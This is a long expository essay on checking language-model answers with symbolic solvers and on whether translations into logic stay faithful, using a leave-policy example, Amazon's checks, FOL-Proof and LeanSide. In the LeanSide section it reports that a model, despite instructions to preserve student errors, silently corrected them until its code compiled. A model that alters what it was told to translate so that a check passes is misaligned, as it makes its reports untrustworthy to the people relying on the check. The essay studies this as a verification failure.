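Two systems from 2023 replaced the hand-written rules with a language model's translations. In Logic-LM, the model translates a whole problem into a formal language and passes it to a solver. If the solver reports an error, the model can revise its translation. LINC uses first-order logic, which has symbols for "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some". It generates several translations, runs a theorem prover on each and takes a majority vote on the results.

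Both systems translate the entire problem at once. Canoğlu and Qara (2026) point out in *Prove What You Can* that a single faulty clause can then ruin the whole attempt. Neither system keeps a permanent store of rules that people could correct once and reuse.

*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) describes a different design, in which the language model supplies facts to a logical system. Separate prompts test whether the model can verify an answer and whether it can refute it. The model might do both, and in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction. The design therefore uses a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every statement.

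### One check, worked in full

Suppose an employer has this rule: "Staff with over 12 months' service may take leave unless their fixed-term contract ends within six months." An employee tells a chatbot that she has 14 months' service and asks whether she can take leave. The chatbot replies that she qualifies.

Four variables are enough to write this in logic:

- m is her length of service in months.
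- F is true if she has a fixed-term contract.
- e is the number of months until that contract ends.
- L is true if she may take leave.

The rule, the fact and the answer then become:

rule: m > 12 → (L ↔ ¬(F ∧ e ≤ 6))

fact: m = 14

answer: L

In words, the rule is that someone with more than 12 months' service may take leave unless they are on a fixed-term contract that ends within six months.

The answer follows if it is true in every case that fits the rule and the fact. A solver tests this by looking for an exception. As Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *SymDiag*, it adds the negation of the answer and checks whether all the statements can still be true together:

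rule ∧ (m = 14) ∧ ¬L

Since 14 is more than 12, the rule reduces to L ↔ ¬(F ∧ e ≤ 6). L is false, so F ∧ e ≤ 6 must be true. The solver can satisfy this with F = true and e = 3. The chatbot's answer therefore does not follow from what it was told, because an employee with 14 months' service and a fixed-term contract ending in three months fits all of it but is not allowed to take leave.

The solver then tests the answer itself:

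rule ∧ (m = 14) ∧ L

An employee with a permanent contract satisfies this, so the answer does not contradict the rule either. The two cases differ in the type of contract, which is the missing fact. The chatbot can now ask about the contract or add the condition to its answer.

The two tests have four possible combinations of results. The last column gives the names Amazon uses in its commercial version of this check.

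| What the employee has said | Could "you qualify" be false? | Could it be true? | Verdict | Amazon's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months' service | Yes | Yes | Does not follow | Satisfiable |
| 14 months' service, permanent contract | No | Yes | Follows | Valid |
| 14 months' service, fixed-term contract ending in 3 months | Yes | No | Contradicts the rule | Invalid |
| Facts that the rules say cannot occur together | No | No | The facts conflict with the rules | Impossible |

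The name "Satisfiable" is easy to misread as approval. It means only that the answer could be true.

The leave rule is simple enough to check by eye. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) gives a harder example about a park. A pensioner with $35.40 wants to visit in the low season, and a chatbot says this is not enough. With the full senior discount, she would pay $35.75. But the park also sells credits at 60 cents each, and each credit pays for a dollar of admission. Using credits reduces her discount, but with 15 of them she would pay $35.34 in total, including tax. The solver found this case, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, both now old models, accepted the chatbot's answer.

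The solver returned "Satisfiable" in this example because it treated the purchase of credits as an unknown fact. But the pensioner is free to buy them, so the chatbot's answer was wrong. Someone reading the verdict still has to notice whether an unknown is a missing fact or a choice the person can make.

### Amazon's checks on policy questions

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells this kind of check to companies that run chatbots. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow a company's rules. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* that the method was more than 99 percent sound. An and colleagues' paper is a later version of that paper, with more detailed results.

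The system first uses language models to turn a policy document into formal rules, which people can inspect, test and correct. *ATA* (2025) describes a similar approach for terms and conditions, in which each document is formalized once and experts can optionally correct the result. When a chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into the same variables. A solver checks whether the translations agree in meaning. By default, the system gives a verdict only if all three do.

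Amazon's logic can handle arithmetic but can't express "every" or "some". It gives up expressiveness for speed, which Lenat refused to do. It works for a rule about one employee's leave, but a rule such as "every team must have at least one member on duty" would be harder to write.

For the main test, An and colleagues started with a set of questions about 59 documents. They used the original answers as valid examples and altered others, for instance by removing a necessary condition. This produced 377 valid examples and 186 that the checker should not pass. They ran the checker on each example three times, for 1,689 decisions. Nobody corrected the automatically generated rules beforehand.

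They define soundness as

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)

The checker wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions, for a soundness of 99.4 percent. However, it approved only 169 of the 1,131 valid answers, or 14.9 percent.

A checker can score well on this definition of soundness by approving very little, and one that never approved anything would score 100 percent. An and colleagues acknowledge this and also report the share of valid answers that are approved. They chose this definition of soundness because their customers want to know how often any given request will lead to a wrong approval. A person who has just received an approved answer instead needs to know the share of approvals that are wrong, which is given in the fourth column below.

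| Checker | Soundness (%) | Valid answers passed (%) | Approvals that were wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINC | 99.9 | 6.6 | 1.3 |
| Amazon's checks, three translations | 99.4 | 14.9 | 5.6 |
| Amazon's checks, one translation | 98.4 | 28.0 | 7.8 |
| Three language models as judges, unanimous | 98.2 | 32.4 | 7.6 |
| Logic-LM | 98.0 | 18.6 | 13.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 97.1 | 55.0 | 7.3 |
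| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 93.0 | 86.3 | 10.8 |

About one in 18 of Amazon's approvals was wrong, compared with about one in 14 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 working without a solver. Chance could easily explain that difference, and Claude approved nearly four times as many valid answers. Amazon's formal check approved far fewer wrong answers in total, 10 against Claude's 49. It suits a company that can send most answers to a person for review and cares mainly about avoiding wrong approvals, but it would be of little use to one that wants to automate most of its answers. LINC was even stricter, but it failed to produce a usable translation in 696 of the 1,689 attempts.

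An approval's reliability also depends on how often the chatbot is right. In this test, where a third of the answers should have failed, the checker passed 14.9 percent of the valid answers and 1.8 percent of the others. At those rates, about 98.7 percent of approved answers would be valid if the chatbot were right 90 percent of the time, and about 89 percent if it were right half the time.

In a case study of Ryanair's refund policy, human corrections to the rules raised the share of valid answers that the checker passed from 25 to 45.5 percent and reduced wrong approvals from two to zero. The study had only 62 test cases, 18 of which should have failed. A checker that wrongly passed 15 percent of such cases would still have about a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes in 18 attempts. About a third of the tests were new to the people who corrected the rules.

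One correction concerned an exception in the refund rules. Under the policy, passengers who miss a flight that operated get no refund, but a later passage allows refunds for passengers who were denied boarding. The automatic translation made the first rule absolute, so when a chatbot correctly told a passenger who had been denied boarding that she could get a refund, the system returned the verdict "Impossible". Cyc's default rules allow for such exceptions, but in Amazon's system someone has to write them into the rule.

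A chatbot can also use the verdicts to revise its answers. With policies from six businesses, the share of answers that the checker passed rose from 9 to 46 percent after three rounds of revision. Most of the gain came from adding missing conditions, as the chatbot could do in the leave example. But the same checker judged the revisions, so the increase doesn't show that more answers were correct. In a separate experiment, An and colleagues used 14 questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable from the documents. After up to ten rounds of revision, Amazon's checker passed an answer to one of these questions, and the purely neural checkers passed between 9 and 14.

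The checks have practical limits too. Each one takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, and policies with tables or cross-references are hard to formalize without human help. The errors in the test were artificial, so the results may not apply to the mistakes that chatbots actually make.

AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* adds that a "Valid" verdict covers only what the policy's variables can represent. A student might say, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the checker might approve this. The mathematical guarantee applies to the formulas, but the user has to rely on a language model to translate the English into them.

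### Putting the rules in the prompt

Formal rules can also guide a model when no solver checks the result. Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026) do this in *VERAFI*, a system that answers questions about companies' financial filings. They used Amazon's tools to produce more than 80 formal rules, such as "return on assets is equal to net income divided by average total assets". They then added rules to the instructions for Claude Sonnet 4, which could also use a calculator, run Python code and search the web.

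A language model judged the answers, which concerned filings from four companies, including Boeing and the chipmaker AMD.

| System | Factually correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude with retrieved documents | 52.4 |
| The same, with calculator, Python and web search | 90.4 |
| The same, with the rules in the prompt | 94.7 |

The tools account for 38 of the 42 points gained. Akinfaderin and Subramanian credit the rules with the remaining 4.3 points, but they don't state how many questions they used. Their figures for how often the system found a relevant document are all multiples of 1/21, which suggests they used 21. In that case, a single question is worth more than 4.3 points.

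It is also unclear how much the formal notation contributed. Akinfaderin and Subramanian say that the prompt contained each rule in both logic and English, but their published algorithm and prompt include only the English. Nothing stopped the model from giving an answer that broke a rule. *VERAFI* is therefore good evidence that giving a model a calculator and other tools helps, but weak evidence that formal rules help and no evidence about formal checking.

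### Proving each step separately

Canoğlu and Qara's method avoids translating a whole problem at once. It has three stages:

1. A language model breaks its argument into steps and states which premises or earlier steps support each one. It also gives a verdict of true, false or uncertain.
2. Each step is translated into first-order logic, and a theorem prover keeps only those that follow from their stated support.
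3. If the model's verdict was "uncertain", the prover tries to prove the conclusion, and then its negation, from the premises and the proven steps. A verdict of "true" or "false" stands.

Suppose an employee has over 12 months' service and a permanent contract. The model might correctly infer that her contract is not fixed-term, then stop and answer "uncertain". The prover would keep that step, combine it with the leave rule and prove that she may take leave.

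Canoğlu and Qara tested the method on 817 problems from four sets, using five models, including GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.3. Three of the sets allow all three verdicts. FOLIO has problems written by experts, ProofWriter has simple generated rules, and ProverQA has problems that take six to nine steps. The table gives average accuracy across the five models.

| Method | FOLIO (%) | ProofWriter (%) | ProverQA (%) |
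|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in ordinary language | 80.9 | 87.0 | 65.0 |
| Logic-LM | 83.1 | 81.6 | 73.9 |
| LINC | 78.0 | 96.4 | 64.8 |
| Canoğlu and Qara's own translation of the whole problem | 77.5 | 97.2 | 71.5 |
| Step by step, with repair | 88.4 | 96.8 | 78.8 |

Proving steps separately had a clear advantage on FOLIO and ProverQA. On ProofWriter, where the sentences are easy to translate, handling the whole problem at once worked about as well. On the fourth set, PrOntoQA, most methods scored close to 100 percent.

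The third stage changed 378 verdicts from "uncertain" to "true" or "false". Of these, 326 corrected a mistake, 19 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 33 replaced one wrong answer with another. In 41 of the 52 changes that ended in a wrong answer, the translated premises contradicted each other, so the prover could prove any statement. One cause was an exclusive "either … or" that was translated as inclusive. A paraconsistent logic might have prevented some of these errors.

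The prover achieved most of the improvement using only the original premises, so part of the benefit came from giving "uncertain" cases a second attempt, not from checking the model's steps. But checking mattered when the prover used those steps, because including the ones that had failed lowered average accuracy by more than two points.

Valid steps did not guarantee a correct verdict. On ProverQA, the models' verdicts were right 65 percent of the time when the prover had confirmed every step, and 57 percent of the time when it had confirmed only some. The models often made sound inferences but stopped before reaching the conclusion. Full confirmation was a better sign of a correct verdict on ProofWriter, where the figures were 91 and 66 percent.

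The method also leaves confident answers unchecked. If a model says "true" after a faulty argument, the answer stands. When Canoğlu and Qara let the prover overturn such answers, it changed only 10 to 15 of 2,500, and slightly more of them got worse than got better. Leaving confident answers alone was therefore sensible for raising accuracy on this test, but the user gets no proof for most answers. They recommend whole-problem translation for people who need a certificate.

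Other systems check the steps of a model's reasoning for faults. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) translates each step into first-order logic and identifies the premises it relies on. Cui and colleagues translate the reasoning in two independent ways, which helps them tell a bad step from a bad translation. On 240 pieces of reasoning that people had checked by hand, their system's F1 score for detecting faulty reasoning was 70.7 out of 100. This was better than the alternatives they tried, but not good enough to rely on alone.

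### The case for certified correctness

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) argue in *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* that symbolic checking is necessary when an answer must obey strict rules. They limit this claim to tasks where people can state the rules exactly, checking an answer takes much less work than finding one, and breaking a rule has serious consequences.

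The main example is Sudoku, in which a completed grid is quick to check but can be hard to find. SATNet, a neural network, solved 98.3 percent of puzzles like those it had trained on, which had 31 to 42 digits filled in, but 3.2 percent of harder puzzles with 17 to 34 digits. A more recent network, AKOrN, solved 89.5 percent of the harder puzzles after thousands of attempts at each. NeurASP, which uses a network only to read the digits and a solver to fill in the grid, never broke a rule when it read the digits correctly.

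Like Queloz and Beckmann, Kong and colleagues object that an accuracy score does not show which answers are wrong. A checker can supply that information, so they propose that no answer should reach the user without passing one:

output = the network's answer, if it passes the check; otherwise the solver's answer

With AKOrN, 89.5 percent of the hard puzzles would pass at once and the solver would handle the rest. Every completed grid that reached the user would obey the rules.

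Kong and colleagues want the check to be compulsory, because a language model that chooses when to call a solver may answer without calling it, describe the problem incorrectly or ignore the result. Amazon's checks do not meet this standard by themselves. They report a verdict without blocking the answer, and the company that runs the chatbot has to decide what happens next.

The argument is convincing for tasks like Sudoku, because there is no good reason to skip a perfect check that takes less than a millionth of a second. But the conclusion is partly true by definition, since Kong and colleagues define a certified system as one in which every answer passes a symbolic check. This leaves open whether users need certified answers.

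They would give up the thesis if a purely neural system broke the rules in less than 1 percent of unfamiliar cases. Such a system would still provide no certificate for any single answer, which suggests that a good record might be enough. By this test, the dispute is about error rates, as defenders of reliability already see it.

The argument is also weaker when the input is ordinary language. Kong and colleagues say that a system remains certified if a language model translates the problem and a sound checker accepts the result. Amazon's system has that design, but it passed 1.8 percent of the answers it should have rejected, because a correct solver can't detect errors in the translation. Kong and colleagues' programming example has a similar problem. GPT-4 solved 91 percent of a set of coding tasks after revising its code using tests it had written, but passing such tests doesn't prove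 that a program is correct.

### When there are no agreed rules

Many important questions do not meet the first of Kong and colleagues' conditions. Doctors disagree about whether a treatment is worth its side effects, and courts have to decide what counts as "reasonable". If the leave policy also excluded anyone whose absence would "seriously disrupt" their team, a programmer could add a variable D for serious disruption, and the solver could reason about D correctly. But a manager would still have to decide whether D was true, and that might be the only point in dispute.

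Kong and colleagues reply that partial certification is better than none. In drug discovery, for example, a program can enforce the known rules of chemical bonding while a network estimates toxicity. This is a fair answer if users know which part has been checked. A chatbot that labels a whole paragraph "verified" after checking one number in it could do more harm than one that adds no label.

A proven statement can also mislead. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that people regularly draw unsupported conclusions from true statements. For example, "permanent staff with over 20 months' service may take leave" follows from the leave rule, so a solver would pass it. But an employee with 14 months' service would naturally conclude that she has to wait. Chan and colleagues suggest asking language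 models to look for such problems, since the models tend to draw the same unsupported conclusions as people.

### Cost, and rules that go out of date

Cyc shows how much work a broad set of rules can take, though language models have made narrow sets much easier to produce. Amazon's system turned a 274-page document into 1,467 rules automatically, and correcting the Ryanair policy took several hours. But as the number of rules grows, so do the need for expert review and the chance that two rules will interact unexpectedly.

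Rules also have to be kept up to date. If the employer in the leave example raised the minimum service from 12 months to 18, the old formula would still yield a valid proof that a permanent employee with 14 months' service qualifies, and the advice based on it would be wrong. AWS has customers save a fixed version of each policy before using it, so that it's possible to check later which rules a verdict relied on, but someone has to replace that version whenever the policy changes. A language model that reads the current document each time avoids this problem, though it may misread the document.

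The maintenance is probably worth it for a leave policy that changes once a year and affects thousands of staff. It is harder to justify for medical knowledge in general, where new evidence appears constantly and guidelines sometimes disagree.

### Whether better models make the checker unnecessary

Some of the evidence for symbolic checking is already out of date. Kong and colleagues cite GPT-5's score of 33 percent on hard Sudoku variants, but stronger models have since replaced GPT-5. In Canoğlu and Qara's tests, Qwen 3.5 Flash solved 85.2 percent of the FOLIO problems when it answered directly, but only 75.8 percent when it fully translated each problem for a prover.

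Kong and colleagues answer that larger models will improve average performance without guaranteeing any single answer. That is true, but a guarantee matters less as errors become rarer. Suppose a chatbot is right 99 percent of the time and Amazon's checker performs as it did in the test. About 0.12 percent of approved answers would be wrong, compared with 1 percent of all the chatbot's answers. But the checker would approve only about 15 percent of answers, and staff would have to review the rest, nearly all of which would be correct. The reduction in errors could be smaller than this, because the mistakes that a better model still makes may be harder to catch.

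Better models should also translate more accurately, as An and colleagues point out, so models that work alone will not necessarily gain an advantage as models improve. A checker that approved 80 percent of valid answers with the same low rate of wrong approvals would be much more useful than the current one. A fair comparison would give the same new model the same policy questions with and without a solver, and count the errors that reach users and the correct answers that staff have to review.

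## Checking that the translation into logic keeps the meaning

A solver proves things about formulas. If the formula for a leave rule differs in meaning from the rule in the staff handbook, the proof may be valid but apply to a different rule. A translation is faithful if the formula is true in exactly the cases where the original sentence is true. The solver can't establish this because it works only with the formula.

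### One rule, three mistranslations

Take the leave rule again: "Staff with over 12 months' service may take leave unless their fixed-term contract ends within six months." To keep the example simple, suppose the policy adds that nobody else may take leave. As before, m is months of service, F means a fixed-term contract, e is the months until it ends, and L means that the person may take leave. A faithful formula is

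L ↔ (m > 12 ∧ ¬(F ∧ e ≤ 6))

Priya has a permanent contract and exactly 12 months' service. Tom has 14 months' service and a fixed-term contract that ends in three months. Neither is allowed to take leave, but a chatbot tells both that they can. The last two columns show the solver's result for that answer.

| Translation | Formula | Priya | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | L ↔ (m > 12 ∧ ¬(F ∧ e ≤ 6)) | Contradicts the rule | Contradicts the rule |
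| "Over 12" read as "12 or more" | L ↔ (m ≥ 12 ∧ ¬(F ∧ e ≤ 6)) | Follows | Contradicts the rule |
| "Unless" read as "if" | L ↔ (m > 12 ∧ F ∧ e ≤ 6) | Contradicts the rule | Follows |
| "Unless" read as "or" | (m > 12 → (L ∨ (F ∧ e ≤ 6))) ∧ (m ≤ 12 → ¬L) | Contradicts the rule | Does not follow |

In the second and third rows, a false answer passes with a valid proof.

The translation in the last row is less dangerous. Logic textbooks often translate "A unless B" as "A or B", which leaves open whether someone in Tom's position may take leave. The solver can no longer refute the chatbot's answer, but it doesn't approve it either. This formula is weaker than the rule, so anything that follows from it also follows from the rule. Translating a rule too weakly can therefore make the solver miss some correct approvals, but it can't produce a false one.

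The danger is reversed when translating the chatbot's answer. If the answer is "you may take leave whenever you like" and the translation keeps only L, the solver may verify a weaker claim than the one the employee reads.

### Errors of form and errors of meaning

Software easily catches errors of form, such as a missing bracket, a variable not introduced by "every" or "some", or a relation that has two terms in one place and three in another. The system can send the error message back to the model for another attempt, or restrict the model to tokens that keep the formula grammatical.

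All the formulas in the table are grammatical, so their errors are errors of meaning. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) lists several common kinds. The examples here are invented.

| Error | Sentence | What the formula says |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers in the wrong order | Every team has a member on duty | One person is on duty for every team |
| Lost negation | Contractors may not take leave | Contractors may take leave |
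| Reversed "if" | Anyone who may take leave has over 12 months' service | Anyone with over 12 months' service may take leave |
| Missing condition | Staff may take leave if their manager agrees | Staff may take leave |
| Swapped roles | The employee must notify the manager | The manager must notify the employee |
| Wrong term | Parental leave is paid | Sick leave is paid |

Clark and Katz had three small models translate deliberately long sentences into logic. Of the 3,000 formulas, 1,288 had syntax errors. Another 1,020 were well formed but did not match the answer key, though some of these may have differed from it only in their choice of names. Results from models with about 7 billion parameters are weak evidence about the leading models, but they show that passing a grammar check does little to guarantee that a formula keeps the sentence's meaning.

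*Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, an October survey by Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), explains why errors of meaning are harder to catch. A formula's symbols mean nothing by themselves. L could stand for "may take leave" or "is on leave", and the solver would treat it the same way. A formula is therefore faithful only relative to a glossary and a set of background assumptions.

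The choice of glossary also limits what the formula can express. "Every student passed some exam" could become a formula about students, exams and a relation of passing between them, or a formula with a single property, "passed some exam". Both are acceptable, but the second cannot express which exam a student passed. If two translators choose different glossaries, a program cannot reliably match their symbols. Brunello and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the glossary in advance and then testing whether the formulas are logically equivalent.

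They call checking meaning an "open challenge". They compare remedies qualitatively because studies define the task differently and the answer keys contain errors. They conclude that strong reasoning models do well with simple prompts when given the glossary, and that training a small model can be cheaper for a single subject. Splitting the task into stages or showing the model similar examples can help further. Voting over several translations reduces errors of form, especially for weaker models. Solvers give rigorous feedback on only part of the problem, such as whether a set of rules contradicts itself. A language model acting as judge can assess the whole meaning, but its judgment isn't guaranteed to be correct.

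Most researchers test translations indirectly, by checking whether a prover reaches the right verdict. In the leave rule example, however, the faithful formula and the one with "12 or more" both give the correct verdict for an employee with 14 months' service and a permanent contract. The accuracy of a solver pipeline therefore does not measure how faithful its translations are.

### Translating the formula back

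In back-translation, a language model puts the formula into ordinary language, and a person or program compares the result with the original sentence. *VeriTrans* (2026) describes a system that compares the two by word overlap and accepts a formula if the similarity is at least 75 percent. On 2,100 specifications, it accepted about 68 percent of the formulas. About 94 percent of those led to the right verdict, but so did 94.5 percent of all the formulas, so the rejected formulas must have been about as good as the accepted ones. The paper states that the procedure does not test whether the sentence and the formula have the same meaning.

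A solver can make a stricter comparison. Hall and Eiers (2026) tested this on 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which filters the blood of patients with kidney failure, in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated the requirements into formulas, the formulas back into English, and that English into new formulas. The solver found all 64 new formulas equivalent to the first ones. Of 144 requirements for a pain-relief pump, 135 matched on the first attempt. The mismatches included lost "otherwise" clauses and missing constraints from tables.

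This test has a large blind spot because it starts from the first formula instead of the original sentence. Suppose a model turns "over 12 months" into m ≥ 12. It could correctly describe that formula as "at least 12 months" and correctly translate the description back into m ≥ 12. The two formulas match, so the test misses the mistake. Hall and Eiers compared the original and reconstructed texts only by embeddings, which often change little when a sentence is negated.

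Clark and Katz adapted this kind of round trip for their small models. On one set of simple rules, it accepted 90 percent of correct formulas but rejected only 22 percent of formulas with a deliberate error. On their longer sentences, it accepted less than 1 percent of correct formulas.

Back-translation is more useful when a person reads the result. Someone who sees "at least 12 months" beside "over 12 months" can spot the difference in seconds. The model that writes the back-translation shouldn't have the original sentence in its input, though, because it may copy the original wording, and the reader would then miss the mistake.

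### Comparing independent translations

Hall and Eiers also had Claude translate each hemodialysis requirement five separate times, at a high temperature so that the formulas could vary. For each pair of formulas, A and B, a solver looked for a case that fits A but not B, and for one that fits B but not A. If neither exists, the formulas are equivalent. For the first two formulas in the table about Priya and Tom, the solver would return a case like Priya's, with m = 12 and a permanent contract.

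For 12 of the 64 requirements, the five attempts produced formulas that were not all equivalent. The average over all 64 was 1.59 different formulas per requirement, so those 12 must have averaged about four. One cause was an overlap between two requirements that set thresholds for detecting air in the blood line. One covered "0 to 200 mL/min" and the other "200 to 400 mL/min", so it was unclear which applied at exactly 200 mL/min.

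Hall and Eiers treat such disagreement as a sign that the text is ambiguous. They are right about the air thresholds, but a model that sometimes misreads a clear phrase, such as "over 12 months", would produce the same disagreement. A person can use the solver's example to see where to look, but still has to work out whether to correct the text or the translation.

Claude then used these examples to rewrite the 12 requirements, and all five translations of each one agreed. This shows that the new wording is clear to Claude, but not that it matches what the machine's designers meant. Either threshold would make a clear rule for 200 mL/min, but only an engineer can say which is safe, so Hall and Eiers show the rewritten requirement to the user for review.

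Comparing translations also misses mistakes that they share. If a model misreads a phrase in 90 percent of its attempts, the chance that all five attempts contain the misreading is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. This is the same problem of consistent errors, but in the translator. Brunello and colleagues note that different families of models tend to make different mistakes, which is a reason to use more than one family.

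Another check, whether the translated rules are consistent with one another, can miss translation errors. Hall and Eiers wrote a faulty version of each of the 64 requirements and substituted them into the full set one at a time. The solver found no contradiction in any of the 64 faulty sets, even when a requirement to disconnect the patient and sound an alarm below 33°C had become its opposite. They detected 63 of the faults by comparing the new formula with the original, but someone translating a rule for the first time has no original formula to use for comparison.

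A subtler problem arose with two requirements on venous pressure. One is that the software must stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the pressure falls below its lower limit. The other is that the pressure is always at least 22.5 mmHg away from that limit. The second may be an instruction about where to set the limit, but its formula treats the gap as a fact, which makes the emergency in the first impossible. Because no case with low pressure fits the rules, the solver would accept any answer about what the machine must do in that emergency, including "nothing". Hall and Eiers' audit flagged the alarm requirement as redundant, and they leave it to an engineer to decide which of the two to change.

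### Readings from a grammar

FOL-Proof, which Clark and Katz introduced in November 2026, does not rely on a language model for its verdict. It starts from the English Resource Grammar, a large set of rules that linguists wrote by hand for analysing English sentences, and works in three steps:

1. The grammar produces every analysis of the sentence that it can find.
2. Fixed rules turn each analysis into one or more formulas. "Every student saw a teacher" yields two, one in which all the students saw the same teacher and one in which they may have seen different ones.
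3. A solver checks whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of these.

FOL-Proof certifies a formula that matches at least one reading of the sentence. It rejects a formula if it completes the search without finding a match, and abstains if the search ends early without one. Allowing several readings makes sense because audits cited by Clark and Katz found more than one legitimate formula for up to 48 percent of the sentences in some collections.

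FOL-Proof's verdicts on translations by language models agreed with the answer key at least 99.7 percent of the time on four benchmarks. It made no mistakes in a separate test on 2,000 long sentences, each paired with either a correct or a slightly altered formula. The best small language model used as a judge was right 74 percent of the time, because it accepted nearly every correct formula but also half of the altered ones.

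Some of the perfect scores partly reflect how Clark and Katz chose the test sentences. In two tests with altered formulas, they used only sentences whose correct formula FOL-Proof had already certified, so it was bound to accept every correct formula. When they gave it all the correct formulas from ProofWriter, it certified 78 percent and abstained on the rest.

FOL-Proof's few wrong approvals include formulas that mean "No staff may take leave" for sentences like "Some staff may not take leave". The grammar allows this reading, because "not" can apply to the whole sentence, but Clark and Katz acknowledge that speakers would not ordinarily mean it. They suggest that such cases could count as ambiguous, which would raise the accuracy to 100 percent on the two affected benchmarks. I would count them as errors, because an employee who may take leave would receive a certified answer that she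 can't, based on a reading that nobody at her company intended.

Clark and Katz also had the system answer a question only if FOL-Proof had certified every sentence involved. All its answers were then correct, but it answered only 26 to 70 percent of the questions, depending on the benchmark, because a single uncertified sentence blocked a question. When FOL-Proof rejected a formula, the language model could try again up to three times. It obtained a certificate in 5 percent of 500 cases without feedback, 23 percent with a diagnosis of the error, and 63 percent when it could see the closest permitted formulas, though this last figure partly reflects the model's ability to copy.

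FOL-Proof covers only a controlled part of English, and its logic has no arithmetic. At best it could treat "has over 12 months' service" as a single property, which would hide the difference between m > 12 and m ≥ 12. So it couldn't have caught the mistake about Priya.

### Trying concrete cases

A person who can't read formulas can still test a translation by choosing a few cases, deciding the right answer to each, and comparing those answers with the solver's. Six cases are enough to expose all three mistranslations of the leave rule. They combine two lengths of service (12 and 13 months) with three types of contract (permanent, fixed-term ending in six months, and fixed-term ending in seven months).

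The most useful cases to test are at the boundaries. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives an example in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A natural way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Trying zero would immediately reveal the mistake, which no test with positive numbers could find.

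Test cases can't rule out errors that lie between them. The formula with m ≥ 13 in place of m > 12 gives the right answer in all six leave cases but wrongly excludes someone with twelve and a half months' service. The tester also has to know the right answers, and the text is often least clear about the boundary cases.

### What experts found in student proofs

Expert review is the most direct check. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) used it to evaluate a system that checks students' linear algebra proofs. A student writes a proof in ordinary language, a language model translates each step into Lean, and the student sees the verdict and a back-translation of the step. The model that writes the back-translation is given only the Lean code and its error messages, so it can't copy the student's words.

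The study covered 137 proofs from 23 sessions. Two researchers who knew the course judged whether each step's translation was faithful, and the course instructor settled disagreements. The two researchers reviewed the same proofs for only a fifth of the sessions.

| Student's step | Steps | Unfaithful translations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,038 | 18 | 2% |
| Incorrect | 117 | 22 | 19% |

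The translations were least faithful for incorrect steps, which are the ones a checker is meant to catch. In 12 cases, the language model silently corrected the student's mistake while revising its code until it compiled, despite instructions to preserve mistakes. For example, a student might leave out a transpose and so multiply two matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean can't express such a product, so a faithful translation would not compile.

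For incorrect steps, LeanSide's checking was much more reliable than its translation. Of the 95 incorrect steps it translated faithfully, it passed only one, which it had misclassified as a repeated fact that needed no proof. For correct steps, checking was less reliable than translation. LeanSide wrongly rejected 40 of the 1,020 correct steps it translated faithfully, or 4 percent. Because faithfulness differed so much between correct and incorrect steps, a company that checks a chatbot's answers should measure it separately for false answers, where a translator that is faithful 98 percent of the time for true answers may do far worse.

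Experts also make mistakes when they translate text into logic. Specialists wrote the formulas for the FOLIO problems, and a prover confirmed that the formulas gave the expected verdicts. Brunello and colleagues report that a later audit still found many incorrect or ambiguous formulas in part of the set.

### When only the statement needs reading

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is written in Lean and is 17 million lines long. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function is closely tied to the prime numbers.

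The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines long, but nobody had to read them all to know that it is correct, because Lean checks every step and the check would fail if there were a gap anywhere. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, two of the 175,187 files contain the whole claim, and the others contain the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden extra assumption.

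It remains to check that the Lean statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The statement was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that volunteers put the statement in a separate file that relies only on Mathlib. Two independent programs then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also presents the theorems as they appear in Lean and explains why they have the intended meaning.

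The statement would still be wrong if Mathlib had defined the zeta function incorrectly. Mathematicians can check the definition against facts they have known for centuries. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* lists several that Mathlib proves from its definition, including ζ(2) = π²/6 and Euler's formula linking the function to the primes. These serve the same purpose as the concrete cases for the leave rule, but each is a theorem with an agreed answer, and some cover infinitely many values.

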